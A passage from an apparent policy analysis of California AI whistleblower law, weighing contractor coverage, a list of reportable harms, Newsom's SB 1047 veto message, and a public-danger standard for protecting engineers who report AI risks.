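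Another objection is the expert panel's concern about the cost of new reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative replies that most of the affected companies already comply with the EU Directive, which protects contractors. However, the Directive allows but does not require companies to open their internal channels to contractors, so some might still have to expand theirs. California could also avoid most of this cost by protecting contractors who report to the Attorney General, without requiring companies to give them access to internal channels.

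Adding a list of harms is the only one of the three changes that could help in all the lawful cases, but its effect would depend on the wording. If the list used the phrase "unlawful discrimination", it would add almost nothing to the general statute. If it covered any gap between ethnic groups, it would protect the engineer who objects to a justified job requirement, along with many people who merely disagree with a company's policy. A list would also leave out harms that nobody had thought of when the Legislature wrote it.

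Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 offers some support for a list. He criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system "involves critical decision-making or the use of sensitive data". A hiring model is involved in critical decisions, and a collection of private chats is sensitive data. However, he was discussing companies' safety duties, not whistleblowers.

The public-danger standard would fill the clearest gap, because a chatbot can endanger people's lives without breaking the law. For bias and privacy, changing the underlying law would often work better than a list. If California banned companies from training AI models on chats that users have deleted, even with the users' names removed, the general whistleblower statute would protect an engineer who reported a violation, and the Attorney General would have grounds to stop it.
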